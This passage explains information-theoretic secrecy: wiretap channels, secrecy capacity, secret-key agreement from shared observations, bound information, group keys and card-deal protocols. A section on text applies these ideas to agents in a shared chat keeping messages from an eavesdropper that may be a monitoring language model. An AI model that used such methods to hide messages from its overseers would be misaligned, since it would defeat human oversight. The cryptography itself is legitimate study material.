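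For example, suppose the sender has three signals, A, B and C. The ally cannot tell A from B but always recognises C. The eavesdropper can tell A from B, but hears C as A half the time and as B the other half. To send a secret bit U, the sender tosses a coin to choose A or B if U is 0, and sends C if U is 1. The ally reads U correctly every time, while the eavesdropper is equally likely to hear A or B whatever U is, so each signal carries one secret bit. Without the coin toss, so that U = X, the formula gives at most about 0.69 bits per signal.

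Random binning also uses random choices, but the ally has to work out which codeword the sender picked, and this takes up part of its channel. In the three-signal example, the ally never learns how the coin landed. El Gamal and Kim show that this extra noise does not help whenever the ally's reception is at least as informative as the eavesdropper's for every way of choosing X, as it is in the degraded case.

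### Sending faster than the secrecy capacity

A sender may accept some leakage in order to tell the ally more. Let R be the number of bits per symbol that it tells the ally, and let d be the eavesdropper's equivocation as a fraction of the secret, so that d = 1 is full secrecy. For binary channels like those in the example, the achievable combinations are those with

R ≤ C_m, d ≤ 1 and R × d ≤ C_s,

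where C_m is the capacity of the channel to the ally. With error rates of 5% and 20%, the best equivocation at each rate is:

| Rate to the ally | Best equivocation | Leakage per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.44 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.55 | 79% | 0.11 |
| 0.71 | 61% | 0.28 |

The product R × d is the number of bits per symbol that stay hidden. Once the sender's rate exceeds the secrecy capacity C_s, that number stops growing, and every further bit sent to the ally also reaches the eavesdropper. The ally can therefore learn at most C_s bits per symbol more than the eavesdropper, just as a secret key K lets the ally learn at most H(K) bits more.

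For degraded channels in general, Wyner replaced C_s in the last condition with Γ(R), the largest value of I(X;Y) − I(X;Z) over all distributions of X for which I(X;Y) is at least R. Γ(R) can fall as R rises, because the distribution that gets the most information to the ally is not always the one that keeps the most from the eavesdropper.

A sender can also fill the eavesdropper's channel with a second secret instead of random digits. Leung-Yan-Cheong and Hellman prove that if C_s is more than half of C_m, as it is here, the sender can transmit two independent secrets at a combined rate close to C_m, with each fully protected when taken alone. Each secret supplies the randomness that hides the other, so learning one helps expose the other, much as with a reused one-time pad. In the example, each secret has about 0.36 bits per digit, and an eavesdropper who learned one from another source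 could recover about 0.28 bits per digit of the other.

### Why more power doesn't help much

For radio, the standard model adds random noise with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the signal. If the sender transmits with power P, and the noise power is N₁ at the ally's receiver and N₂ at the eavesdropper's, Leung-Yan-Cheong and Hellman show that the secrecy capacity is the difference between the two ordinary capacities:

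C_s = ½ log₂(1 + P/N₁) − ½ log₂(1 + P/N₂),

provided N₂ is the larger. The tradeoff between rate and equivocation has the same form as before. If the eavesdropper has four times as much noise as the ally (N₁ = 1, N₂ = 4), the capacities in bits per symbol are:

| Power | To the ally | To the eavesdropper | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.33 | 2.35 | 0.98 |
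| 1,000 | 4.98 | 3.99 | 1.00 |

However much power the sender uses, the secret rate never exceeds ½ log₂(N₂/N₁), which here is 1 bit. At high power, any further increase helps the eavesdropper almost as much as the ally.

The sender also has to know how well the eavesdropper hears. If the eavesdropper in the binary example misreads 10% of the digits instead of the assumed 20%, its channel carries 0.531 bits per digit, but the sender has supplied only 0.278 bits of randomness. The remaining 0.253 bits per digit carry information about the secret, so more than half of the secret leaks. Leung-Yan-Cheong and Hellman warned that an error of a few decibels could destroy secrecy when the two receivers are close in quality. They thought the method better suited to cases where the eavesdropper picks up stray emissions from a computer or terminal, and its signal may be hundreds or thousands of times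 weaker than the intended receiver's.

### When the eavesdropper hears at least as well

If the eavesdropper's reception is as good as the ally's or better, the imitation argument applies and the secrecy capacity is zero, which neither a better code nor more power can change. For instance, an eavesdropper that misreads 5% of the digits can add errors until it matches an ally that misreads 20%. Y is then statistically no better than a noisier copy of Z. Adding noise never increases mutual information, so I(U;Y) is at most I(U;Z) for every U.

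The sender can sometimes change who hears better. With several antennas, it can aim its signal away from the eavesdropper. A helper who doesn't know the secret can also transmit interference, as Poor (2009) describes, though this works only if the interference harms the eavesdropper's reception more than the ally's. If neither is possible, the sender and ally can sometimes still produce a key through two-way public discussion.

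### Adding a key or a shared view of the channel

Keys and noise work well together. Schaefer, Khisti and Poor (2017), in *Secure Broadcasting Using Independent Secret Keys*, review the case in which the sender and the ally share R_K bits of key per symbol. For a degraded eavesdropper, the secrecy capacity is

C_s = max min{I(X;Y) − I(X;Z) + R_K, I(X;Y)}.

Each bit of key adds one secret bit until the whole capacity of the ally's channel is secret. In the example with 5% and 20% error rates, making the whole capacity secret takes 0.278 bits of key per digit, compared with 0.714 for a one-time pad alone.

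The sender can get this saving by using the encrypted part of the message as the filler. With 1,000 digits and 278 bits of key, the sender encrypts 278 bits of the secret with a one-time pad. The result looks random to the eavesdropper, so it can replace the random choice of codeword that protects the other 436 bits. The ally decodes everything and removes the pad to recover all 714 bits. Alternatively, the key can help select the codeword. The ally already knows the key, so this part of the selection uses none of the ally's channel capacity.

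If the eavesdropper hears better than the ally, the eavesdropper's noise doesn't help the sender, so only the key protects the secret. The secrecy capacity is then the smaller of the key rate R_K and the capacity of the ally's channel. The same holds in Shannon's original case, where everyone hears perfectly.

The key doesn't have to exist in advance. A radio link often has conditions that vary from moment to moment, such as fading, and the sender and the ally may both be able to observe them. Chia and El Gamal (2010), in *Wiretap Channel with Causal State Information*, turn this shared view, called the channel state S, into a supply of fresh key:

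1. The sender and the ally divide their transmissions into long blocks and record the channel state during each one.
2. At the end of a block, each puts its record through the same public rule, which assigns every possible record to one of many numbered bins. The bin number is the key.
3. In the next block, the sender encrypts part of its message with this key. If the ally hears better, it protects the rest by random binning.
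4. Meanwhile both record the new block's conditions, which will supply the key after that.

The first block carries no secret because there is no key yet. The proof is difficult because the eavesdropper keeps receiving signals that depend on earlier keys. Chia and El Gamal show that it learns only a negligible amount about those keys per symbol, as long as the allies extract less key than H(S|Z), the eavesdropper's remaining uncertainty about the state.

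If the eavesdropper hears better, and the state affects neither party's reception, the secrecy capacity is

C_s = max min{H(S), I(X;Y)}.

In one example, the eavesdropper receives every digit perfectly, while the ally misreads 10%. The shared state has an entropy of 0.53 bits per digit, which is exactly what the ally's channel can carry. Everything the sender can tell the ally can therefore be secret, even though the eavesdropper has the better receiver. The formula assumes that the eavesdropper cannot observe the state, which would otherwise provide no key.

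### What counts as noise in text

Agents in a shared chat usually all read the same characters. Y and Z are then identical, so I(U;Y) − I(U;Z) is zero for every U, and the secrecy capacity is zero without a key or other side information. Deliberate typos, vague wording and decoys don't change this, because they are only ways of turning U into X. They confuse the ally as much as the eavesdropper unless the ally knows how to interpret them, and that knowledge then acts as a key.

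The closest thing to noise in text is a message that the eavesdropper never sees. The eavesdropper may monitor only some of the channels, keep only a sample of the traffic, or store summaries and delete the originals. Ozarow and Wyner studied a model of this kind in *Wire-tap channel II* (1984). The sender encodes its data into N bits, the ally reads all of them, and the eavesdropper reads any μ of them that it chooses. The ally sees only N − μ bits that the eavesdropper doesn't, so at most N − μ bits can stay hidden. With the parity scheme, a sender can spread one secret bit over ten messages so that an eavesdropper learns the bit if it reads all ten and nothing about it if it misses any.

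Wyner's proof relies on noise that keeps some information from ever reaching the eavesdropper, so it does not cover an eavesdropper that has the full transcript but misunderstands it. Such an eavesdropper may be a weaker language model than the ally, or may miss an allusion, but it can reread the text, ask other models, or wait for a better one. Secrecy of this sort depends on the eavesdropper's limited ability, as computational secrecy does, but it is not based on a well-studied mathematical problem.

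Misunderstandings are also rarely independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the eavesdropper has swapped the sender's code words for 0 and 1, so that it misreads either every digit or none. If the sender hides a bit in the parity of ten digits, ten misreadings cancel out, and the eavesdropper gets the bit right every time. The scheme is meant to leave the eavesdropper guessing, but here it protects the bit less than sending it as a single digit, which the eavesdropper would misread 20% of the time.

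A lasting difference in what the listeners know is better treated as side information than as noise. *Shannon's Secrecy System With Informed Receivers and its Application to Systematic Coding* (Merhav, 2018) shows that side information can provide some "inherent secrecy" even when there is no key and everyone receives the message perfectly. If the sender transmits only what the ally still needs, and the eavesdropper has no side information, the eavesdropper's equivocation can be as high as the mutual information between the secret and what the ally already knew. The scout's report on the cache provided 1 bit of this secrecy. But that bit was something the ally already knew, and the bank, the only news in the sender's message, leaked completely. To hide something new, the sender and the ally must turn what they both know into a key.

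## Making a key from shared knowledge

Two agents who have observed roughly the same events can often make a key from what they saw, even if an eavesdropper hears everything they say to each other afterwards. *Secret key agreement by public discussion from common information* (Maurer, 1993) and *Common randomness in information theory and cryptography* (Ahlswede and Csiszár, 1993) set out the standard model. The sender observes X, the ally observes Y and the eavesdropper observes Z. All three know the joint probability distribution of X, Y and Z, and they observe many independent draws from it. The sender and the ally then talk for as long as they like over a public channel that the eavesdropper can read but not alter.

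At the end, each of them computes a key. The two keys must match with probability close to 1 and be nearly uniformly random, and the eavesdropper must learn almost nothing about them from Z and the conversation together. The secret-key rate, S(X;Y‖Z), is the largest number of key bits per observation that any protocol can achieve. As Ribeiro (2017) recounts in *Challenges in information-theoretic secret-key agreement*, Maurer and Wolf proved that requiring strong secrecy does not lower this rate.

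### Why talking cannot create a key

The imitation argument shows that two agents with only private coins cannot make a key. A second proof, using mutual information, also bounds how large a key two agents can make when they share some knowledge.

Let X include any coins the sender tosses privately, and Y any that the ally tosses. The sender's first message, F₁, depends only on X, so

I(X;Y) = I(F₁;Y) + I(X;Y|F₁).

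The information that X and Y share once F₁ is public is therefore at most I(X;Y). The ally's reply has the same effect with the roles reversed, and so does every later message. If F is the whole conversation, then I(X;Y|F) ≤ I(X;Y). A key K that both can compute, and that F does not reveal, is part of what they still share after the conversation, so

H(K) = H(K|F) ≤ I(X;Y|F) ≤ I(X;Y).

If X and Y are unrelated, the right side is zero and no key can be made. Talking can reduce shared knowledge but never increase it. Shannon's proof that a perfect cipher needs a long key covered only one-way messages. Maurer extended the proof to conversations in 1993, according to Jost, Maurer and Ribeiro in *Information-Theoretic Secret-Key Agreement*.

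The same steps, conditioned on Z throughout, give a second limit, I(X;Y|Z). The first limit, I(X;Y), is how much the sender and the ally have in common if the eavesdropper observes nothing. The second is how much they have in common from the point of view of someone who already knows Z.

### From similar observations to an identical key

A protocol can have up to three stages:

1. In advantage distillation, the sender and the ally talk publicly to find observations on which they probably agree, and discard the others.
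2. In reconciliation, the sender publishes enough information for the ally to correct the remaining differences.
3. In compression, usually called privacy amplification, they shorten their common string to remove whatever the eavesdropper knows about it.

The last two stages are enough if the eavesdropper knows less than the ally about the sender's observation. Suppose the sender and the ally have each recorded seven random bits, their records differ in at most one position, and the eavesdropper has seen none of the bits. The sender and the ally number the positions in binary, from 001 to 111. The sender has 1s at positions 2, 3 and 6. It adds these position numbers without carrying, 010 + 011 + 110 = 111, and broadcasts the total. The ally has 1s at positions 2, 3, 5 and 6, which add up to 010. It adds the two totals in the same way, 111 + 010 = 101, and gets 5, so it flips its fifth bit.

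The eavesdropper has now learned three bits about a seven-bit string, so the sender and the ally discard digits 1, 2 and 4 and use the other four as the key. Whatever those four digits are, exactly one choice of digits 1, 2 and 4 produces the total 111, so the eavesdropper learns nothing about the key from the broadcast.

For long strings, reconciliation takes about H(X|Y) public bits per observation, which is how uncertain the ally is about X. The eavesdropper's uncertainty starts at H(X|Z), and the public bits reduce it by at most H(X|Y). Compression can extract nearly all of the difference:

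S(X;Y‖Z) ≥ H(X|Z) − H(X|Y) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Z).

This lower bound is how much more the ally knows than the eavesdropper about the sender's observation. It has the same form as the secrecy capacity of a degraded wiretap channel. If the ally publishes the corrections instead of the sender, the bound is I(X;Y) − I(Y;Z). The sender and ally can use whichever option gives the larger bound.

When the eavesdropper has its own observations, the sender and the ally don't know which digits are safe to keep, so they publicly choose a random hash function that mixes the whole string into a shorter one. Each digit of the key can be the parity of many digits of the string, as in the parity scheme for wiretap channels. The leftover hash lemma determines how much shorter the key has to be. Recent designs have the same structure. For example, *Sparse Regression Codes for Secret Key Agreement* (2025) uses one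 code to agree on noisy continuous measurements and then applies hashing.

### Overtaking a better-informed eavesdropper

Advantage distillation lets the sender and the ally make a key even when the eavesdropper starts out knowing more about the sender's bits than the ally does. Maurer's example is a satellite that broadcasts random bits to everyone. Suppose the sender and the ally each misread 20% of the bits, the eavesdropper misreads 15%, and all the errors are independent. The sender's bit differs from the ally's 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time, but from the eavesdropper's only 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 29% of the time. This gives I(X;Y) = 0.096 and I(X;Z) = 0.131, so the lower bound is negative. If the sender went straight to reconciliation, the eavesdropper could use the corrections to repair its copy.

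Instead, the sender and the ally use a repetition code on blocks of three satellite bits:

1. The sender received 011. It picks a random bit C, say 1, adds it to each of the three, and broadcasts 100.
2. The ally adds its own three bits to the broadcast. If it also received 011, it gets 111 and accepts C = 1.
3. If the ally received 010, it gets 110. The digits disagree, so it tells the sender to discard the block.

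The ally accepts a wrong value only if all three of its bits differ from the sender's. Its error rate on accepted blocks is therefore

0.32³ / (0.32³ + 0.68³) = 0.033/0.347 = 9.4%.

Ribeiro shows that the eavesdropper's best strategy is to add its own bits to the broadcast and take the majority. The eavesdropper differs from the sender on 19% of the bits where the sender and the ally agree, and on half of those where they disagree. Its error rate on accepted blocks is 13.4%.

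| Bits per block | Blocks kept | Ally's error rate | Eavesdropper's error rate | Key bits per 1,000 satellite bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 32% | 29% | none |
| 2 | 56% | 18.1% | 24.7% | none |
| 3 | 35% | 9.4% | 13.4% | 5.6 |
| 4 | 22% | 4.7% | 11.5% | 4.7 |
| 5 | 15% | 2.3% | 6.1% | 2.9 |

The last column applies the lower bound to the accepted bits. The method works because the sender and the ally choose to keep only the blocks on which they seem to agree. The eavesdropper has to guess all of those blocks, including the ones where its own three digits are not all the same.

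With blocks of two, the ally already makes fewer errors than the eavesdropper but still has slightly less information, 0.317 bits per accepted block against 0.319. This is because the eavesdropper can tell which of its guesses are more reliable by checking whether its two digits agree, while the ally's accepted blocks all look equally reliable.

This example uses 30,000 satellite bits in blocks of three and applies the limits for long strings. The ally accepts about 3,472 of the 10,000 blocks, and about 328 of the accepted bits are wrong. Correcting them takes about 1,566 public bits. The eavesdropper's uncertainty about the accepted bits was 1,735 bits before correction, so at least 169 bits of uncertainty remain, and compression turns these into a key of about 169 bits.

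Repetition is wasteful because one disagreement spoils a whole block. The parity-check protocol is an improved version in which the sender announces the parity of each pair of bits. If the ally's parity matches, both keep the first bit; otherwise they drop the pair. They then repeat this with the surviving bits. Two rounds give the same error rates as blocks of four, but leave 99 bits out of every 1,000 instead of 56, which raises the yield from 4.7 key bits to 8.4.

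Maurer and Wolf proved that the sender and the ally can make some key whenever the eavesdropper makes any errors and they each do better than chance. *On the Secret-Key Rate of Binary Random Variables* (Gander and Maurer, 1994) derives a positive key rate even when the eavesdropper's reception is orders of magnitude more reliable than theirs.

The rate may be tiny, however. Jost and colleagues let the satellite choose its signal strength and assume that the eavesdropper's channel has Q times the capacity of the sender's or the ally's. They prove that the best rate per satellite bit falls in proportion to 1/Q², and that the parity-check protocol achieves this scaling. A satellite with a fixed power supply can partly compensate by sending weaker bits faster, so by their measure the rate per second falls only as 1/Q. They think Q could be about a million if the sender and the ally use mobile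 phones.

They also acknowledge that the model favors the sender and the ally. It assumes that the eavesdropper records each bit as a plain 0 or 1, although the raw signal would also indicate which readings to trust. It also assumes that errors are independent. If the eavesdropper misread only bits that the sender or the ally also misread, selecting the blocks on which the sender and the ally agree would help the eavesdropper more.

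### When only the sender can speak

The repetition protocol needs the ally to reply. If it can't, and the eavesdropper's error rate in the satellite example is no higher than either of the others', the key rate is exactly zero. For one-way messages, Ahlswede and Csiszár found a complete formula:

S→(X;Y‖Z) = max [I(U;Y|V) − I(U;Z|V)].

The sender computes U from X, possibly with added randomness, and then computes V from U. It publishes V and bases the key on U. The maximum is over all ways of computing U and V. Setting U equal to X and leaving V blank gives the simple lower bound.

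A sender can sometimes make more key bits by adding errors to its own data. Holenstein and Renner give an example in *One-Way Secret-Key Agreement and Applications to Circuit Polarization*. The sender's bit X matches the ally's 90% of the time, while the eavesdropper knows X for certain 59% of the time and otherwise knows nothing about it. The ally has 0.531 bits of information about X and the eavesdropper has 0.59, so the simple bound guarantees no key bits. But if the sender privately flips 16.5% of its bits to produce U, the ally has 0.219 bits of information about U and the eavesdropper has 0.209. The sender can then make about 10 key bits from every 1,000 observations.

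Holenstein and Renner prove that a one-way key is possible in this kind of example exactly when α² > β, where β is the chance that the eavesdropper knows the bit, and α is the chance that the ally's bit matches the sender's minus the chance that it differs. In the example, α = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so β must be below 0.64. If the ally can reply, the repetition protocol raises this limit to 8/9. Holenstein and Renner also show that efficient protocols can reach any rate below the one given by the one-way formula.

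*Secret Sharing Schemes from Correlated Random Variables and Rate-Limited Public Communication* (Sultana and Chou, 2025) gives explicit codes that reach the best one-way key rate when the sender can publish only a limited number of bits. Suppose the ally's bits differ from the sender's 5% of the time and the eavesdropper has no observation. Letting the ally recover all of the sender's bits takes 0.286 public bits per observation and yields 0.714 bits of key. If the sender first flips 10% of its bits at random, it needs 0.115 public bits per observation and gets 0.416 bits of key.

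### Correlation that the eavesdropper creates

The limit I(X;Y|Z) can be too high, because learning Z can make unrelated things look related. If the sender and the ally toss separate coins and the eavesdropper learns only whether the results match, then I(X;Y|Z) is 1 bit, because anyone who knows whether they match can work out one result from the other. But the sender and the ally don't know whether they match, so they share no information from which to make a key.

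Maurer and Wolf (1997), in *Unconditionally secure secret key agreement and the intrinsic conditional mutual information*, removed this false correlation by letting the eavesdropper blur its own observation. An eavesdropper that discards information cannot become more dangerous, so any limit on the key rate against the blurred observation is also a limit against Z. The intrinsic information is the lowest limit obtainable in this way:

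I(X;Y↓Z) = inf I(X;Y|Z̄),

where Z̄ ranges over everything the eavesdropper could produce from Z alone. It is never higher than I(X;Y), which is what blurring Z completely gives, or I(X;Y|Z), which is what leaving it alone gives.

The intrinsic information can be zero even when I(X;Y) and I(X;Y|Z) are both positive. In an example from Maurer and Wolf, half the time the sender, the ally and the eavesdropper all receive the same number, either 2 or 3. The other half of the time, the sender and the ally receive independent random bits, and the eavesdropper learns the sum of those bits modulo 2. Here I(X;Y) = 1.5 bits and I(X;Y|Z) = 0.5 bits. But the eavesdropper knows every 2 and 3, and if it replaces each sum with a random bit of its own, the sender's and ally's values have no correlation left given what it holds. The intrinsic information is therefore zero, and no key is possible.

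Maurer and Wolf conjectured that positive intrinsic information always makes some key possible. They proved this for cases like the satellite example, in which all three parties receive the same random bit through independent channels.

### Bound information

The conjecture is false. Nicolas Gisin and Stefan Wolf suspected this in 2000 by analogy with quantum physics, where some states take entanglement to create but yield none of the standard, fully entangled pairs. They used the term "bound information" for the classical counterpart, a correlation that takes secret bits to create but cannot produce any. Pauwels, Gisin and Renner proved in *Bipartite Bound Information Exists* (2026) that two parties can have it. Researchers had already found examples with three or more parties trying to share a key.

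Their example works like this:

1. The sender and the ally each receive a random bit, X and Y. The two bits agree five times in nine.
2. A hidden bit L equals their common value if they agree. If they differ, L is a fair coin toss.
3. The eavesdropper sees L half the time and a blank the other half.

We can see why no key is possible by considering a different eavesdropper, which sees a bit J, a copy of L that is wrong one time in five. Given J, X and Y are independent. For instance, if J = 0, each is 0 with probability 2/3 whatever the other is. So I(X;Y|J) = 0, and the sender and the ally cannot make a key against this eavesdropper.

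The real eavesdropper is better informed. Let U be anything that depends on X and Y, such as part of a key. Since Z shows L exactly half the time,

I(U;Z) = ½ I(U;L).

An error rate of one in five leaves at most (1 − 2/5)² = 9/25 of the information, so

I(U;J) ≤ 0.36 I(U;L).

A protocol that hid a key from the real eavesdropper would therefore also hide it from the imaginary one, which is impossible. A theorem by Gohari, Günlü and Kramer makes the argument hold for any number of observations and any amount of conversation.

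The intrinsic information is nevertheless positive. Pauwels and colleagues show that if the eavesdropper could blur Z until X and Y became independent, it could also produce J from Z, and that it cannot do this. Let r₀, r₁ and r_b be the chances that it outputs J = 1 after seeing 0, 1 or a blank. When X and Y are both 0, it sees 0 or a blank with equal probability, and J should be 1 one time in five. When both are 1, it sees 1 or a blank, and J should be 1 four times in five. So

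(r₀ + r_b)/2 = 1/5 and (r₁ + r_b)/2 = 4/5.

Subtracting gives r₁ − r₀ = 6/5, but two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

The imitation argument allowed for this possibility. The real eavesdropper has more bits than the imaginary one about everything that matters, but it cannot garble its observation to produce the imaginary one's. To create such bits from scratch in public, while telling the eavesdropper no more than Z does, the sender and the ally would have to use up secret key at a rate at least equal to the intrinsic information. In this example, the intrinsic information is at most I(X;Y), which is 0.009 bits per observation.

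The construction came from a long exchange between the researchers and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which identified the theorem used to prove that no key can be produced. Pauwels and colleagues also proved that the distributions Gisin and Wolf suspected of having bound information in 2000 do not have it, because they yield a key whenever creating them requires any secret bits. It remains open whether a source with bound information can help produce a key when combined with another source.

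### The missing formula

No general formula for the secret-key rate exists when both sides can speak. Even for the satellite example, Jost and colleagues describe the rate as hard to approximate for most error rates. The best general upper bound builds on the device of an imaginary eavesdropper. In a simpler form, which Abin and Gohari (2025) study in *On the Source Model Key Agreement Problem*, it is

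S(X;Y‖Z) ≤ min over J of [I(X;Y|J) + I(X,Y;J|Z)].

The first term limits the key rate against an eavesdropper that sees J. The second is a penalty for anything J reveals about X and Y that Z does not. If J is a noisy copy of Z, the penalty is zero, so this bound is always at least as tight as the intrinsic information.

Abin and Gohari look for the simplest case that such bounds leave unsettled. X and Y are single bits, and the eavesdropper learns their XOR, which shows only whether they agree. If X is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the ally's errors are symmetric, the XOR doesn't help in guessing X. Then I(X;Z) = 0 and the lower bound equals I(X;Y), so the bounds settle this case.

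The XOR does help an eavesdropper in unbalanced cases. Suppose both bits are 0 with probability 60%, both are 1 with probability 20%, and each of the two ways they can differ has probability 10%. An eavesdropper who learns that the bits agree becomes more confident that X is 0. The simple lower bound is 0.159 bits per observation, and the upper bound I(X;Y) is 0.192.

Abin and Gohari prove that when the eavesdropper sees the XOR of two bits X and Y, the best known upper bound on the key rate equals I(X;Y) for every such pair. The bound is therefore the same as if the eavesdropper saw nothing. XOR is the only non-constant function of X and Y for which this is true whatever the bits' joint distribution. Applying the bound to long strings of observations does not improve it. Abin and Gohari conjecture that the true rate is lower than I(X;Y) for some pairs of bits, but proving this would take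 a new kind of upper bound.

### Keys for groups

A sender that wants to inform several allies with one broadcast needs a key that they all share. If the eavesdropper hears only the public conversation and has no observation of its own, the best rate has an exact formula, which Imre Csiszár and Prakash Narayan found:

C = H(X₁, …, X_m) − R_CO.

The first term is everything the m agents know between them. The second, the rate of "communication for omniscience", is the least they must say in public for every agent that needs the key to learn everything all m agents observed. The eavesdropper hears this communication, and the agents can compress what the eavesdropper still doesn't know into a key.

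For example, three agents have met in pairs, and each pair has privately tossed two coins. Agents 1 and 2 know a₁ and a₂, agents 2 and 3 know b₁ and b₂, and agents 1 and 3 know c₁ and c₂. Each agent therefore lacks two of the six bits. Three public messages are enough:

1. Agent 1 broadcasts a₁ + c₁.
2. Agent 2 broadcasts a₂ + b₁.
3. Agent 3 broadcasts b₂ + c₂.

Agent 1 knows a₂ and c₂, so it gets b₁ from the second message and b₂ from the third. The other two work out their missing bits the same way. The group knows 6 bits and has published 3, which leaves a 3-bit key, such as a₁, b₁ and b₂. The eavesdropper learns nothing about these bits. *Perfect Secret Key Generation for a class of Hypergraphical Sources* (2026) identifies some sources of this general kind for which keys with exactly zero leakage reach the capacity.

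To show that the three agents can't do better, divide them into k blocks. Every block must be able to work out the whole key. Adding up the blocks' knowledge separately therefore counts the key k times, while their combined knowledge counts it once. This gives the partition bound:

C ≤ [H(block 1) + … + H(block k) − H(all)]/(k − 1).

When each agent is in its own block, the bound is (4 + 4 + 4 − 6)/2 = 3 bits, and the three messages achieve it. When there are two blocks, the bound is the mutual information between them.

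If every agent needs the key, the best partition always gives the exact capacity. But some agents may be helpers, which join the public discussion without needing the key. The bound then uses only partitions in which every block contains at least one agent that needs the key. *Tightness of the Partition Bound for Multiterminal Secret Key Capacity* (Pathegama and Bhattacharya, 2026) shows that this bound is exact for every source if the number of agents that need the key is 2, m − 2, m − 1 or m. For any other number, some source has a capacity below the bound. The smallest such case has six agents, three of which need the key. When the bound is not exact, finding the capacity requires a linear program that assigns weights to many overlapping groups of agents.

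When only a sender and an ally need the key, any number of other agents can help them make it. The key capacity is the smallest mutual information between the two sides of any division of the agents that separates the sender from the ally. In a chain, where each agent's observation depends on the rest only through its neighbours, the capacity is the smallest mutual information between neighbours on the path from the sender to the ally. If that path runs through two helpers and its links have 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5 bits of mutual information, the sender and the ally can make 0.3 bits of key per observation. The sender has to trust the helpers, because the key need not be secret from them in this model.

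A group can create the shared knowledge it needs to make a key. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026), Narayan considered a sender connected to several allies by a noisy channel that the eavesdropper cannot hear. The sender can give the group correlated data by transmitting random symbols over this channel. The group can then reach the highest possible key rate with at most one public announcement from each ally and none from the sender.

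## Short exchanges and unknown eavesdroppers

The secrecy capacity and the asymptotic key rates assume thousands of independent observations and a known eavesdropper. Agents in a conversation may exchange only a few messages about a single event, in front of a listener they know little about. They can still get exact guarantees if their private knowledge is free of noise, as with cards dealt from a deck.

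### Seven cards

A dealer shuffles seven cards numbered 0 to 6 and gives three to the sender, three to the ally and one to the eavesdropper. The sender and the ally want to learn each other's hands by speaking aloud, without letting the eavesdropper learn who holds any card but its own. Mathematicians call this the Russian cards problem, after a Moscow olympiad that set it in 2000.

*A secure additive protocol for card players* (Cordón–Franco, van Ditmarsch and colleagues, 2011) analyses a solution in which each ally announces the remainder when the sum of its cards is divided by 7. For example, the sender might hold 0, 1 and 2, the ally 3, 4 and 5, and the eavesdropper 6.

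1. The sender adds 0 + 1 + 2 and announces 3.
2. The ally knows that all seven cards add up to 21, which leaves 0. Its own cards add up to 12, which leaves 5. The missing card must therefore be 0 − 3 − 5 = −8, which is 6 modulo 7. If the eavesdropper holds 6, the sender holds 0, 1 and 2.
3. The ally announces 5, and the sender finds the missing card in the same way.

Five hands have the sum 3: 012, 046, 136, 145 and 235. The eavesdropper holds 6, so it can rule out 046 and 136. Each card from 0 to 5 appears in at least one of the three remaining hands, but none appears in all three, so the eavesdropper cannot tell who holds any of them. The ally's announcement doesn't help, because the eavesdropper could already calculate it from the total, its own card and the sender's announcement.

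This works for every deal of these seven cards. For any card z that the eavesdropper doesn't hold, five cards remain besides z and the eavesdropper's card. By a theorem in number theory, the sums of three cards chosen from these five take at least 3 × 5 − 3² + 1 = 7 values modulo 7, which is all of them. Some hand without z therefore fits the sender's announcement, and another fits the ally's, so the eavesdropper can't tell which of the two holds z.

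Cordón–Franco and colleagues prove that announcing the sum of one's cards works, with a suitable modulus, whenever the allies hold at least three cards each and the eavesdropper holds one. For example, if the allies hold 0123 and 456 and the eavesdropper holds 7, the first ally can safely announce the sum modulo 8. Announcing it modulo 11 would leave the eavesdropper with only two possible hands, 0123 and 2456, and reveal that the first ally holds card 2, which is in both. If the eavesdropper holds several cards, the other ally learns only the sum of those cards, which is usually not enough to identify them.

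### What the eavesdropper can still infer

After hearing the sum, the eavesdropper still cannot be certain who holds any card, but the probabilities have changed. Beforehand, the sender had a 1/2 chance of holding each card from 0 to 5. Afterwards, the chance is 2/3 for card 1, which is in two of the three possible hands, and 1/3 for card 0. *A case study in almost-perfect security for unconditionally secure communication* (2015) distinguishes this weak security from perfect security, in which the eavesdropper gains no probabilistic information about who holds any card.

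A different announcement achieves perfect security. The sender says its hand is one of 012, 034, 056, 135, 146, 236 and 245. Every pair of cards appears in exactly one of these hands, an arrangement called the Fano plane. Only 012 avoids the ally's cards, so the ally learns the deal. The eavesdropper rules out the hands containing 6, which leaves 012, 034, 135 and 245. Each card from 0 to 5 is in exactly two of these four, so its chance of being in the sender's hand is still 1/2. The sender must pick at random among the six lists of this type that contain its hand, because otherwise the choice of list could reveal more.

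Even this announcement leaks information about combinations of cards. The eavesdropper began with 20 equally likely hands, or 4.3 bits of uncertainty, and now has 4, or 2 bits. If it later sees the sender play 0 and 1, it knows that the third card is 2, whereas after the sum announcement it would have needed to see only the 0.

### Keys from a deal

The sender and the ally can use the eavesdropper's remaining uncertainty as a secret key. Both know which four hands the eavesdropper still considers possible, so they can number these hands 00, 01, 10 and 11 and use the true hand's number as the key. This perfect 2-bit key is enough to hide the location of the cache.

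Michael Fischer and Rebecca Wright studied how to make keys from random deals without trying to reveal the whole deal. Their approach works on pairs of cards:

1. The sender picks one card from its hand and one that it lacks, both at random, and announces the pair without saying which is which. Suppose the pair is 1 and 4.
2. If the ally holds the other card, it says so. The sender and the ally now share a secret bit, which is 0 if the sender holds the lower card and 1 if it holds the higher.
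3. If the ally holds neither card, the eavesdropper must hold one of them. Everyone discards both, and the sender tries again.

The same announcement would have been just as likely if the sender and the ally had held the two cards the other way around, so to the eavesdropper both values of the bit are equally likely. Each failure uses up one of the eavesdropper's cards and one of the allies'. If the ally with more cards always chooses the pair, the allies are sure to get a bit whenever they together hold at least two more cards than the eavesdropper.

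With the seven-card deal, repeating these steps yields two secret bits three-quarters of the time and three bits otherwise. No method can guarantee more than three bits, because the mutual information between the two hands is log₂ 35 − log₂ 4 = 3.13 bits.

Shared coin tosses can also give exact keys from a single round, as they did for the three agents who had met in pairs. A longer exchange would not have improved their rate.

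### Larger teams

In *Secure aggregation of distributed information*, Fernández-Duque and Goranko (2018) consider a team that holds all the cards in a deck, while an eavesdropper with no cards listens. Every member must learn the whole deal without the eavesdropper learning who holds any card. Two allies don't need to communicate, since each knows the other's hand from the start. With three allies, agent 1 might hold cards 1 and 2, agent 2 cards 3 to 5, and agent 3 cards 6 to 9.

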